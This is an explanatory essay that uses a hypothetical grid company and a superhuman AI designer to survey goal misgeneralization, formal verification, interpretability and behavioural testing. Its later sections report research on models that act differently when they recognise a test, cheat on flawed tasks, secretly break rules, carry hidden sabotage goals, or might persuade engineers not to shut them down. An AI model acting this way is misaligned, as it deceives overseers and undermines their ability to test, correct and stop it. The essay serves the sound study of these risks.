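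The approach also needs a reliable reward in the distinguishing levels. The company's simulator can provide one, because it still counts the homes without power when a mast is down. If the company trained on its real records instead, the records for a silent district might contain no blackouts. The adversary could then choose every storm in the archive without finding any regret.

Another possible remedy is to let the agent keep learning in new levels without rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained in the game of the same name with the coin on the right, then continued to learn in levels with the coin elsewhere. The paper reports that the agent correctly went for the coin, although it received no reward information in the new levels. Neither the old rewards nor the new levels settled whether the coin mattered, so something in the algorithm must have favoured the coin as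 the goal. A grid agent would need an algorithm that favoured the goal the company intended.

### Better in training, worse elsewhere

Training can also make an agent worse at tasks it isn't being trained on. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models that do this in a controlled way. They taught the small model Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters. "Alice" correctly answered multiple-choice questions labeled A and refused to answer those labeled B. "Bob" did the opposite. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

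The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions with the label A. The model almost always became Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions but fell from 40% to zero on the same questions with the label B. Training on label B instead had the reverse effect.

They explain the result by treating the model as a mixture of policies,

π(y|x) = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(y|x),

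where x is the question, y is the answer, and wᵢ is the probability of acting on policy πᵢ. If training changes only these probabilities, any policy that earns less than the best average reward in training eventually disappears. What a policy would do elsewhere makes no difference. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that when several policies tie for the best reward, the ones that were more likely at the start pull further ahead. If a half-trained grid agent leaned slightly towards preventing reported blackouts, more training on ambiguous days could therefore strengthen that tendency, even though both goals earned exactly the same rewards.

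Another experiment used years as labels. The model began with characters that answered questions only up to 2024, 2025 or 2026. The researchers trained it on questions from 2025 and then on questions from 2026, as a company might retrain its agent on recent events. Each round improved the answers for that year, but accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero. Similarly, a grid company could retrain its agent after every storm to correct its failures and still not prevent new ones.

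Barzdukas and colleagues put these characters into the models deliberately, with obvious labels and simple questions. Their results show that such failures are possible, but not how often they would arise on their own.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Most modern AI systems go through several stages of training, and goals from one stage can survive the next. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular shape and colour in a maze. Twelve agents had a single goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 had a second stage of training with a goal from a slightly smaller set. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Some of the objects had shapes or a colour that no agent had seen.

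The agents chose fairly consistently, even though nothing in their training specified how to choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite with an agent they had trained to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

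Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage of training. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal reaches a fixed total. In a simplified version, let that total be 4 and let all features learn equally fast:

| Training so far | Red | Black | Cross |
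|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

When the second stage begins, a black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape, so the features "black" and "cross" gain only 1 each. At the end, the black cross is worth 4 and the red cross 5. An agent choosing between them would pick the red cross about 73% of the time, although its most recent training rewarded only the black one.

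The full model also lets some features gain value faster than others and be partly confused with each other. Brown and Young fitted its 57 adjustable numbers to 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, and all the agents were small networks of one type in simple mazes. The result is still a useful warning for the grid company, because starting from a model unrelated to the oracle would keep out most of the oracle's traits but could bring in goals from that model's own earlier training.

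### Whether a superhuman designer would avoid the failure

A superhuman oracle would probably do much better than these researchers. It might notice at once that blackouts and meter reports always agree in the simulator, and add days with broken masts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to be better adversaries, because they should be better at finding or inventing rare situations in which an agent fails. In one of their experiments, an adversary that started with no distinguishing levels still prevented the failure by editing ordinary levels to create them.

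The oracle might also predict which goal a recipe would teach, as Brown and Young's model does for mazes. The ambiguity lemma would then matter less, because the oracle may be able to predict that the recipe will produce the right agent even when the company can't tell which agent it will produce.

Or the oracle could avoid the problem by writing the company's formula into a program. But the program needs an estimate of unserved energy, and if that estimate comes from a model trained only on data from working meters, a lack of readings from the east may lead the model to estimate that everyone there has power. The program would then cut off the east even though its formula was right. A rule for districts that send no readings would prevent this, provided the oracle included one.

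All these remedies depend on the oracle knowing which goal the company meant. The agent that preferred the yellow gem to the red line made a mistake only if its trainers wanted lines rather than yellow things. A more intelligent designer would notice the ambiguity sooner, but couldn't resolve it by studying the training data. The grid has many similar ambiguities, such as whether a two-second interruption counts as a blackout, or whether it matters if a hospital loses its supply but has a generator. The oracle could guess most of the answers from what it knows about people and ask the company about the rest. This would probably work well if the oracle is really trying to give the company what it wants.

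The oracle's skill is no protection if it isn't trying to remove every ambiguity from the training. An oracle that only wants its work to look successful would remove the ambiguities that the engineers might notice and have no reason to remove the others, and a hostile oracle could add some. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately made models that scored well in training and refused to answer elsewhere, and they needed only a small model and a few thousand examples. The company could run a hostile oracle's training recipe itself, watch the scores rise to their maximum and see nothing wrong.

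The oracle itself may have learned to care about looking successful through goal misgeneralization, because "give good answers" and "give answers that people judge to be good" earn the same rewards whenever people judge correctly.

Even a willing oracle could miss something, because the guarantee for regret-based training covers only situations the simulator can represent, and a very capable agent may change the grid in ways the simulator leaves out. For instance, the agent could make electricity so cheap that heavy industry moves into the region and doubles demand. The oracle might foresee that too, but it would have to predict the behaviour of people and businesses as well as machines.

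The company can remove some ambiguities without trusting the oracle. For example, any engineer who has lived through an ice storm can add broken masts to the simulator. But the company would need the oracle to list the ambiguities that no engineer thinks of, and it could not know whether the list was complete.

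## Checking the design by understanding it or proving it safe

The company can't list every way its agent could go wrong, but perhaps it doesn't have to. It could make the oracle show that the design is good, and then check only the oracle's work. This plan relies on the common idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one.

### Where checking is easier than making

Some problems clearly work this way. Someone who wants to split 8,633 into two smaller factors might try dividing it by each prime number in turn and would succeed only at the 24th, but checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. The check works no matter who supplied the answer or why.

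Mathematical proofs are similar. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in an exact language. Its kernel, a small part that users have to trust, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) compare discovering a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, but note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. The engineers would have to understand that code, but not the proof or the design.

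It is much less clear that people can easily check whether a plan is good. Suppose the oracle proposes a repair schedule for next year. An engineer can quickly confirm that it never takes two neighbouring lines out of service at once. Confirming that no cheaper schedule exists means ruling out all the others, which may be as hard as writing the schedule. To judge whether the schedule is good, the engineer must also know what will happen to the grid during the year and what the company would think of it. The engineer can reject the schedule after finding one flaw, but finding none is only weak evidence that the schedule is good. An agent makes decisions every second for years, so to be good it must decide well in a vast number of situations, most of which nobody has imagined.

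### Why no procedure can check every design

The company cannot build a general inspection program that reads any design and correctly reports "safe" or "unsafe". This follows from Rice's theorem. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A behavioural property concerns what a program does, not how its code looks. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether an agent ever takes an action outside its allowed set.

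The theorem follows from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use the same reasoning for harm:

1. Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) always works out correctly whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D.
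2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops. If T never stops, the new program never reaches the harmful part.
4. Harm would therefore reveal whether T stops, for every T and I. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that perfect containment of a superintelligence is impossible, because the container would have to block the AI's program if and only if it would cause harm. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program. They also doubt that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software is correct, could help, because it works only for very restricted programs such as train schedulers. They think inspectors must accept some errors, though the error rate could be very small.

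In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge accepted the theorem but not the conclusion. It pointed out that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

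The company is in an even better position because it can reject any design and needs only one with a proof that the checker accepts. If it rejects a safe design that nobody can prove safe, it loses a good design but doesn't end up with a bad agent. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right verdict on every design, but not one that rejects every design that lacks a valid proof.

A related difficulty also matters less to the company than it seems. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving NP-complete problems, but when the answer is yes, there is always a short piece of evidence that anyone can check quickly. If "safe" is the yes answer, the oracle has to find that evidence and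 the company only has to check it.

Alfonseca and colleagues' example, the busy beaver, gives grounds for both hope and doubt about proving a design safe. A busy beaver is a tiny program that writes the most symbols of any program its size that eventually stops. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, and the preprint *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) noted that about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. Researchers settled the five-state case in 2024, as Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation's Limits* describes, so people can resolve particular cases of an unsolvable problem. But the winning program had been known since 1989, and it took 35 years to prove that no other program of that size could beat it. A grid agent is a far larger program. However, the company can ask for a design written to make proof easy,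 which nobody did for the busy beavers.

### Building from parts with proofs

Because of Rice's theorem, Melo and colleagues recommend starting with a few components and operations that provably have the desired property, and building only what those operations can produce. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

Their exact version uses a judge function J(i, o), which returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation, so it always finishes. Its input also has a fixed length of L bits, so in principle someone could run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply J to each output. But even with 100 bits, a computer checking a billion inputs a second would need about 40 trillion years.

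A filter is more practical. The system applies J to each output before releasing it, and replaces any unacceptable output with a default that J approves. The combined system then always satisfies J, whatever network it contains. The grid company could use a filter to block any command that would overload a line, even if nobody understood the agent's weights.

But a power grid may have no safe default. In a storm, leaving everything as it is can be the worst choice. In the preprint of this work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues also warn that the guarantee can fail when a model runs in a loop, as an agent does. This is because J checks only single outputs. A hundred commands could each be acceptable and together leave the eastern district dependent on one old line. They propose forcing the whole system to reach a final state within a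 limited number of steps, so that someone can judge the result. They stress that this makes it possible to check whether the system is aligned but doesn't make it aligned. The company would still have to write J, which they describe as the main difficulty.

### A design that arrives with its proof

The company could refuse any design that comes without a proof. Software engineers often state what they want to prove in the form

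{P} C {Q},

which means that if P is true before program C runs, Q is true afterwards. Suppose the agent orders electricity from a gas plant that can safely produce 100 megawatts, and C is the line

if order > 100 then order := 100.

P allows the order to be any number, and Q is "order ≤ 100". If the order was above 100, the program changes it to 100. Otherwise it was already 100 or less. These two cases prove Q for every possible order, including those no tester would think to try.

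The best-known large example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's memory and what other programs may do. *Proof Statistics*, published by Trustworthy Systems, the group that verified seL4, gives figures for 2009, when the first proof was finished. seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The team proved 7,500 of the C lines correct, using about 200,000 lines of proof. Design, programming and verification took about 25 person-years, though the team thought it could do the work again in less than 10. Testing and early use had found 16 bugs in the C code, and verification then found 144 more.

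The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of use, while the unverified parts have had several. Later additions have brought the proofs to 1.3 million lines, according to seL4's *Fact Sheet*.

If the grid program had ten million lines and needed the same effort per line as seL4 did in 2009, its proof would have about 270 million lines and take 33,000 person-years. Difficulty doesn't grow in exact proportion to length, but the company's engineers clearly couldn't write this proof, so the oracle would have to write it.

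AI systems can already write very long proofs. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), 30,000 Claude 4.5 Opus agents translated a graduate mathematics textbook of more than 500 pages into Lean, a widely used proof assistant. They produced 130,000 lines in a week, and the cost was no higher than the researchers' estimate for human experts. The lecture *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports second-hand that Claude finished a project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, producing about 14 million lines. If that is accurate, the result is 70 times as long as the original seL4 proof.

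These projects started from mathematics that people had already worked out, and software is harder in some ways. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general coding agents are now better than specialised systems at proving programs correct, but notes that the usual tests leave out programs that do several things at once or share memory, as a grid controller would. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) uses a theorem from seL4 to show why language models struggle with such proofs. A superhuman oracle should do much better, provided a proof exists for the design it chooses.

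The company's engineers would still have to make sure that the oracle's proof never uses "sorry", which Lean lets an author write in place of a missing proof and then build on the unproved statement. They must also look for extra axioms, which are statements the proof takes for granted. The system in *Beyond the Library* (2026) produced machine-checked proofs for seven research papers, but only two of them needed no axioms beyond Lean's own. Software can list a proof's axioms, so this check is easy.

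A deceptive oracle might also exploit a bug in the checker. The company could reduce this risk by using several small checkers written by different people. Nobody has to read the proof, so the oracle can't use it to persuade anyone.

People do have to read the statement that the proof establishes. According to *EconCSLib* (2026), Lean can check hundreds of thousands of lines of AI-written proof without human help, as long as a person who knows Lean confirms that the definitions and theorems mean what they should. Definitions can be wrong even when Lean accepts them. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), the first version of a logical rule about "for all" left out two conditions from the textbook. Lean accepted it, although it allowed false conclusions, roughly like inferring "every line is safe" from "this line is safe". *Paper2Lean* (2026), which formalised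 20 research papers, also needed manual corrections before its release.

### World model, specification and verifier

The proof about the gas plant concerns a number in a computer. To prove anything about power cuts, the company also needs a mathematical description of the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a general method of this kind, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

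- A world model describes how the agent's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the agent meets the specification in the world model, or puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't.

For the grid, the world model might contain the lines, power stations, weather and customers. The specification might be "never disconnect a hospital". The verifier could be a proof checker, with the oracle supplying the proof. None of this depends on how the agent was made, so if nobody can prove anything about the agent as a whole, the verifier could approve each of its plans instead.

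Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. A world model could range from a trained simulator nobody understands to a set of equations that provably simplify the laws of physics. Models that human experts have fully audited fall in between, and building one seems a realistic aim for a power grid.

Where people are involved, the model can specify a range of possible behaviour instead of predicting exactly what they will do, and the proof must hold for the whole range. For example, the company could require a proof that holds for any demand between 2,000 and 6,000 megawatts. A wider range makes the guarantee more valuable but harder to obtain, and an agent that was safe under any demand at all would need an impractical amount of spare capacity.

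The model itself may be wrong. Suppose the chance of a relevant error is at most ε at each step. An agent that provably meets its specification in the model will then meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the grid agent acts once a second and ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability is about 92% for a day but only 55% for a week. To guarantee 97% for a year, ε would have to be one in a billion. The true probabilities may be higher, but the company could rely only on these minimums. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest watching for signs that the model has failed, and approving an agent for a limited time before checking it again. They also recommend a trustworthy backup for systems that people can't simply switch off, and a grid certainly needs one.

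### What a valid proof leaves open

The main objection is that a proof shows only that the design meets the specification within the world model. It doesn't show that the specification captures what the company intends or that the world model is true. Trustworthy Systems compares a specification to a contract, in which the customer may have written something they didn't mean or forgotten something they needed. The seL4 project still tests verified code, partly to find out whether the specification matches what the developers wanted.

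Suppose the oracle proves that its agent will never disconnect a hospital from the power grid. The agent then lowers the voltage to save fuel, and a hospital's scanners stop working. The proof is valid because the hospital is still connected, and the world model may be perfect, but the specification left out the voltage the hospital needs.

Now suppose the specification does cover voltage. The world model shows the hospital on line 14, but builders moved its supply to line 22 last year and nobody updated the model. The agent shuts down line 22 for repairs and the hospital loses power. This time the specification was right and the world model was wrong, though the checker made no mistake in either case.

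The harder an agent searches for plans that use few resources, the more likely it is to find such gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and say that specifications for powerful agents may have to be very accurate. They also require that an agent be able to satisfy a specification completely, unlike a score that it can always try to raise. Once the agent has met the specification, the specification gives it no reason to do more. But if the agent is still trying to save resources, the plans that use the fewest may barely meet the specification.

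*Beyond the Library* describes a partial remedy for mistakes in the specification. AI agents translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. The company could have a different AI check the oracle's specification this way. This would help if the oracle had translated the request badly, but not if the company had forgotten to mention voltage.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that narrow safety properties are much easier to state than everything people want. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI hardware with a remote off switch. The grid company could ask for proofs that:

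- the agent can't alter its own program or the blackout log;
- the agent can't send commands to equipment outside the region;
- the shutdown signal disconnects the agent within one second.

These three properties mostly concern software and wiring, and the engineers know exactly what each one means. A proof of the third would be valuable even if the agent had the wrong goals. But an agent that satisfied all three could still cut off the silent eastern district in an ice storm, or persuade the engineers that they didn't need to send the shutdown signal.

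Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are not achievable in the near term. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the software was free of certain internal faults, not that the rover would land safely. According to one analysis he cites, computer and software failures account for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Dickson also asks how an inspector could know that a machine is the one the proof describes. For the grid, someone would have to confirm that the company had installed the proven program, on hardware that behaved as the proof assumed.

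Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make anything harmful. Proving this would require simulating how a virus behaves in a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple one. A commenter replied that the proposal was only to check sequences against certain known pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body. The reply is fair, and Dickson himself expects proofs about code to be useful in power plants and other infrastructure. But the reply also confirms that proofs are most practical for properties much weaker than "this machine does no harm".

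Dalrymple and colleagues answer the broader objection that way: every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so engineers can argue about them one at a time. The danger is that people will forget the assumptions once they have a proof. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification but complains that many papers overstate what it can do.

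Dickson expected AI to help with writing proofs but not much with building world models, at least until superintelligence arrived, which he thought would be too late. The proofs of 2026 support the first part of his prediction. The second part matters less to this company, because its oracle is already superintelligent and could also write the world model and the specification. But the company would then be checking the design against the designer's own description of the grid. An oracle that wanted to hide the ice-storm problem could leave radio masts out of the world model, and its proof would still pass.

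The engineers could look for such omissions by comparing the model with the grid's records and their own knowledge. They have a better chance of finding them than someone modelling a human body, since people built the grid from parts whose physics is well understood. It would be much harder to check the oracle's account of how customers, businesses and other AI systems would respond to the agent.

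### Reading a trained model's internals

If the oracle hands over a trained model, the company has no readable program to reason about. Interpretability researchers study a model's weights and activations to try to work out how it produces its outputs. The company could use their methods to turn the model into ordinary code, or to look for the model's goals.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes an example of the first approach. An automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote Python code for the same method. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the network's training data. If the company ran the extracted code instead of the network, it wouldn't have to trust that the tool had copied the network faithfully.

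Tegmark calls this a toy example. Unlike addition, running a grid as the company wants has no short, exact definition. The extracted code might also be as long and confusing as any other program for running a grid. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a method for playing it well. By the same reasoning, a readable model of the grid may be easier to get than a readable agent that runs it well.

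Looking for goals directly has produced some encouraging results. The 2026 experiments with cats and owls showed that researchers can find a trait inside a model, sometimes even when the model's behaviour no longer reveals it.

But those researchers knew what to look for, while the company has no list of the goals its agent might have and no version of the agent it knows to be good. Finding one goal might not be enough either, since two parts of the CoinRun agent had learned different goals. An agent designed by a superhuman oracle might also represent the grid using concepts that no engineer has a word for.

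A dishonest oracle could make inspection much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research showing that a designer can hide behaviour in a model so well that finding it is as hard as breaking a cryptographic code. The engineers should reject the agent if they find signs that it plans to mislead them, but finding none would be a much weaker reason to accept it.

The company could also ask for a network that is easier to understand, with separate parts for jobs that engineers can name, such as forecasting demand or choosing which lines to repair. This network might run the grid less cheaply than the oracle's best design, and the engineers would still have to confirm that the part labelled "demand forecast" did nothing but forecast demand.

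## Checking the agent by testing it

Even if the engineers can't understand the design or prove much about it, they can build the agent and watch what it does. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a similar check for an oracle's answers, in which a holder who can't verify every answer stringently verifies a random sample.

Suppose the oracle has given the company 1,000 repair plans, and its experts have time to check 50, chosen at random. If a tenth of the plans are bad, the chance that all 50 are sound is below 1%. The oracle can't hide its bad plans among the ones nobody checks, because the company draws the sample after receiving all the plans. But if the oracle deceives the company only once, with a single bad plan among the 1,000, the experts have just a 5% chance of finding it.

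An agent design is a single answer, so the company has nothing to sample until it builds the agent. It can then run the agent through trials and sample its decisions.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent passes all of n trials, such as simulated emergencies. Let p be its chance of failing any one of them. If the trials are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we look for the p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

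(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the agent could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%. If it makes 10,000 consequential decisions a year, that would mean 30 failures a year. The true number may be zero, but the trials alone can't rule out 30.

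Thirty failures might be acceptable if each one sent a repair crew to the wrong substation. If a single failure could black out the region for a month, the company needs a much longer record. For a 97% chance that none of the agent's 100,000 decisions over ten years causes such a failure, p must be about 3 in 10 million, and showing that takes about 10 million clean trials. A computer could simulate that many, but on the real grid they would take 1,000 years at 10,000 decisions a year.

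The bound also holds only if the trials are independent. If the company builds 1,000 simulated emergencies from 20 weather patterns, and the agent handles every emergency with the same weather in the same way, the company has in effect run only 20 trials. The upper limit is then about 14%. Failures in use may also happen at the same time. An agent that makes a mistake in one district during an ice storm will probably make it in every district that night, when the company has no crews to spare.

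### Trials that differ from later use

The bound applies only to situations like the ones in the trials. If the simulator has no broken radio masts, even a million clean trials don't show what the agent will do when a mast comes down. Trial length also matters. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that tests with a single prompt may not show how a model behaves in real use, where conversations develop over many turns. Similarly, a grid agent's mistakes could build up over months, and a short trial might miss them.

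Even when trials and later use are alike, a small test can miss rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict such failures from tests in which nothing went wrong. They measured how likely each prompt was to produce a bad answer, even if it hadn't produced one yet. Most of the danger often came from the few riskiest prompts. The risk of the worst prompt, p, grew with the number of prompts, and −log p shrank by roughly the same proportion with each tenfold increase.

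For the grid, suppose that the riskiest of 100 simulated days has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of a serious failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 days has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third each time the number of days grows tenfold, the riskiest of 100,000 days has about a 1 in 60 chance of a serious failure, although the company has probably never seen one.

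Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider set of these tests, it underestimated the risk about a third of the time. The method assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues point out that a small early release to real users can partly address this, but not if usage changes over time. If the company could rerun the same simulated day many times, it could use the method to find fragile behaviour in its agent well before anything failed.

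### Agents that recognise a test

The company also has to assume that its agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. An agent may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it behaves well only when it recognises a test, it could pass every trial and then run the grid quite differently.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes joint work with OpenAI on models that secretly break rules. The researchers compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run, which used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In its written reasoning, the early version mentioned being evaluated 2.0% of the time, and the late version did so 20.6% of the time. Nobody had set out to teach the model about tests, so the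 company should expect a very capable agent to learn about them too.

More recent measurements also suggest that models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the same company's older models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

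Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because they asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. That assumption is reasonable for most current models, but the company can't make it about an agent whose honesty it is trying to establish.

Counting how often a model writes that it suspects a test has the opposite weakness, since the model may suspect one without saying so. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that evaluation awareness in its model Claude Mythos 5 was "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of suspicion in the internal activity of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. They found them in about 29% of the records from their main set of behavioural tests, according to the online summary *Evaluation Awareness*.

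### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model might recognise a test and still act as it would have otherwise. Apollo Research found that models sometimes misbehaved even after correctly guessing the purpose of a test, and that they often guessed wrong. But its experiments with OpenAI's o3 showed that reasoning about being evaluated made the model less likely to break rules secretly.

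Anthropic tested this by reducing the internal activity in Claude Opus 4.6 that represents being tested. According to the results quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, and there was little effect elsewhere. This could mean that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. Or the model may recognise misuse partly by noticing something staged about a request, in which case it would notice the same thing in real use.

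The effect varies widely between models. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment in which researchers told ten models to follow a rule that conflicted with some value, such as sympathy. On average, each model followed the rule more often when told it might be monitored, with increases ranging from 5 to 50 percentage points. The model with the largest increase was much smaller than one whose increase was less than half as large, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

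The clearest recent example is a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a sentence that described the task as part of a behavioural benchmark barely changed Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate, which went from 57% to 53%, but it cut Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on almost none of the tasks in a benchmark built to tempt models, a result that on its own would suggest the problem was nearly solved, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its scoring.

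### What no behavioural test can settle

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that tests can leave the same ambiguity as training. Two possible agents might act identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere, for instance because one of them responds to clues about whether it is being tested. In that case, the company can't determine from those tests which one it has. Like the lemma about training, the theorem doesn't show how likely the bad agent is.

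This can happen even if the agent doesn't understand that it is being tested. In Santos-Grueiro's illustration, agents have to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the layouts after testing do. Three agents have the same perfect record in the tests. One relies on the guardrails to find its way and falls in when they are missing, another takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails, and the third is careful everywhere.

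A second result is more useful to the engineers, because it connects the danger to something they can influence:

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest difference between the agent's chance of doing something in a test and its chance of doing it in real use. I measures how much the agent's observations reveal about which of the two it is in, and is zero if they reveal nothing. If the agent can guess correctly 55% of the time, I is about 0.005, and V is at most 10 percentage points. If the agent can always tell, the formula sets no limit on V. The company can make its trials more trustworthy by making them more realistic, for example by running them on the same control software with recorded data from real days. But a 10-point difference would still be far too much for a mistake like cutting off a hospital, so the trials would have to be almost impossible to tell from real use.

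### Choosing a design because it passes

The company could test many designs instead of one, and keep one that passes. Suppose that out of every 1,000 designs, 1 passes all the tests and serves the company, 10 pass without serving it, and 989 fail. The 11 that pass look equally good, so the one the company picks has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of serving it. That is much better than the 1 in 1,000 chance of a blind choice. But after seeing the tests reject 989 designs, the company may well feel much more than 9% sure that the one it picked will serve it.

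Luck causes a similar problem. A design that fails 0.5% of the time has about a 0.7% chance of passing 1,000 trials in a row, so if the company tests 1,000 such designs, about 7 will pass. The 3/n rule would put the failure rate of each of those below 0.3%, when it is actually 0.5%. The rule applies only if the company picked the design before seeing the results. The company can correct for this by putting the chosen design through 1,000 new trials, because a design that passed by luck will almost certainly fail at least once.

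Repeating the same kind of trial won't remove a bad design that passes for a systematic reason rather than by chance. For example, an agent that has learned to prevent only reported blackouts will keep passing in a simulator whose meters never stop reporting. A different kind of trial might remove such designs. If a trial with broken masts eliminated 9 of the 10 bad designs, the company would choose correctly half the time.

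All this assumes that the oracle picks designs at random. An oracle that has learned to make its work look successful would search for designs that pass the tests, and it might offer a hundred bad designs for every good one, while an honest oracle might offer mostly good ones. The test results would look the same in both cases, so the company can't use them to work out the ratio of bad designs to good ones.

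### Repairing an agent until the tests find nothing

When a promising agent fails a test, the company will probably have the oracle repair it and then test it again. Apollo Research points out that training a model against scheming, which means secretly pursuing the wrong goals, can either stop the scheming or make the model better at hiding it, and that these two results look the same from outside.

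In the paper's own experiment, the training reduced o3's rate of secret rule-breaking across 26 varied tests from 13% to 0.4%. o3 also mentioned being evaluated more often, in 4.5% of cases instead of 2.3%, and the researchers think this may explain part of the improvement. They also trained another model, o4-mini, to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then gave it the same anti-rule-breaking training. The model mostly stopped acting on the goal, but further adversarial testing found cases in which it did.

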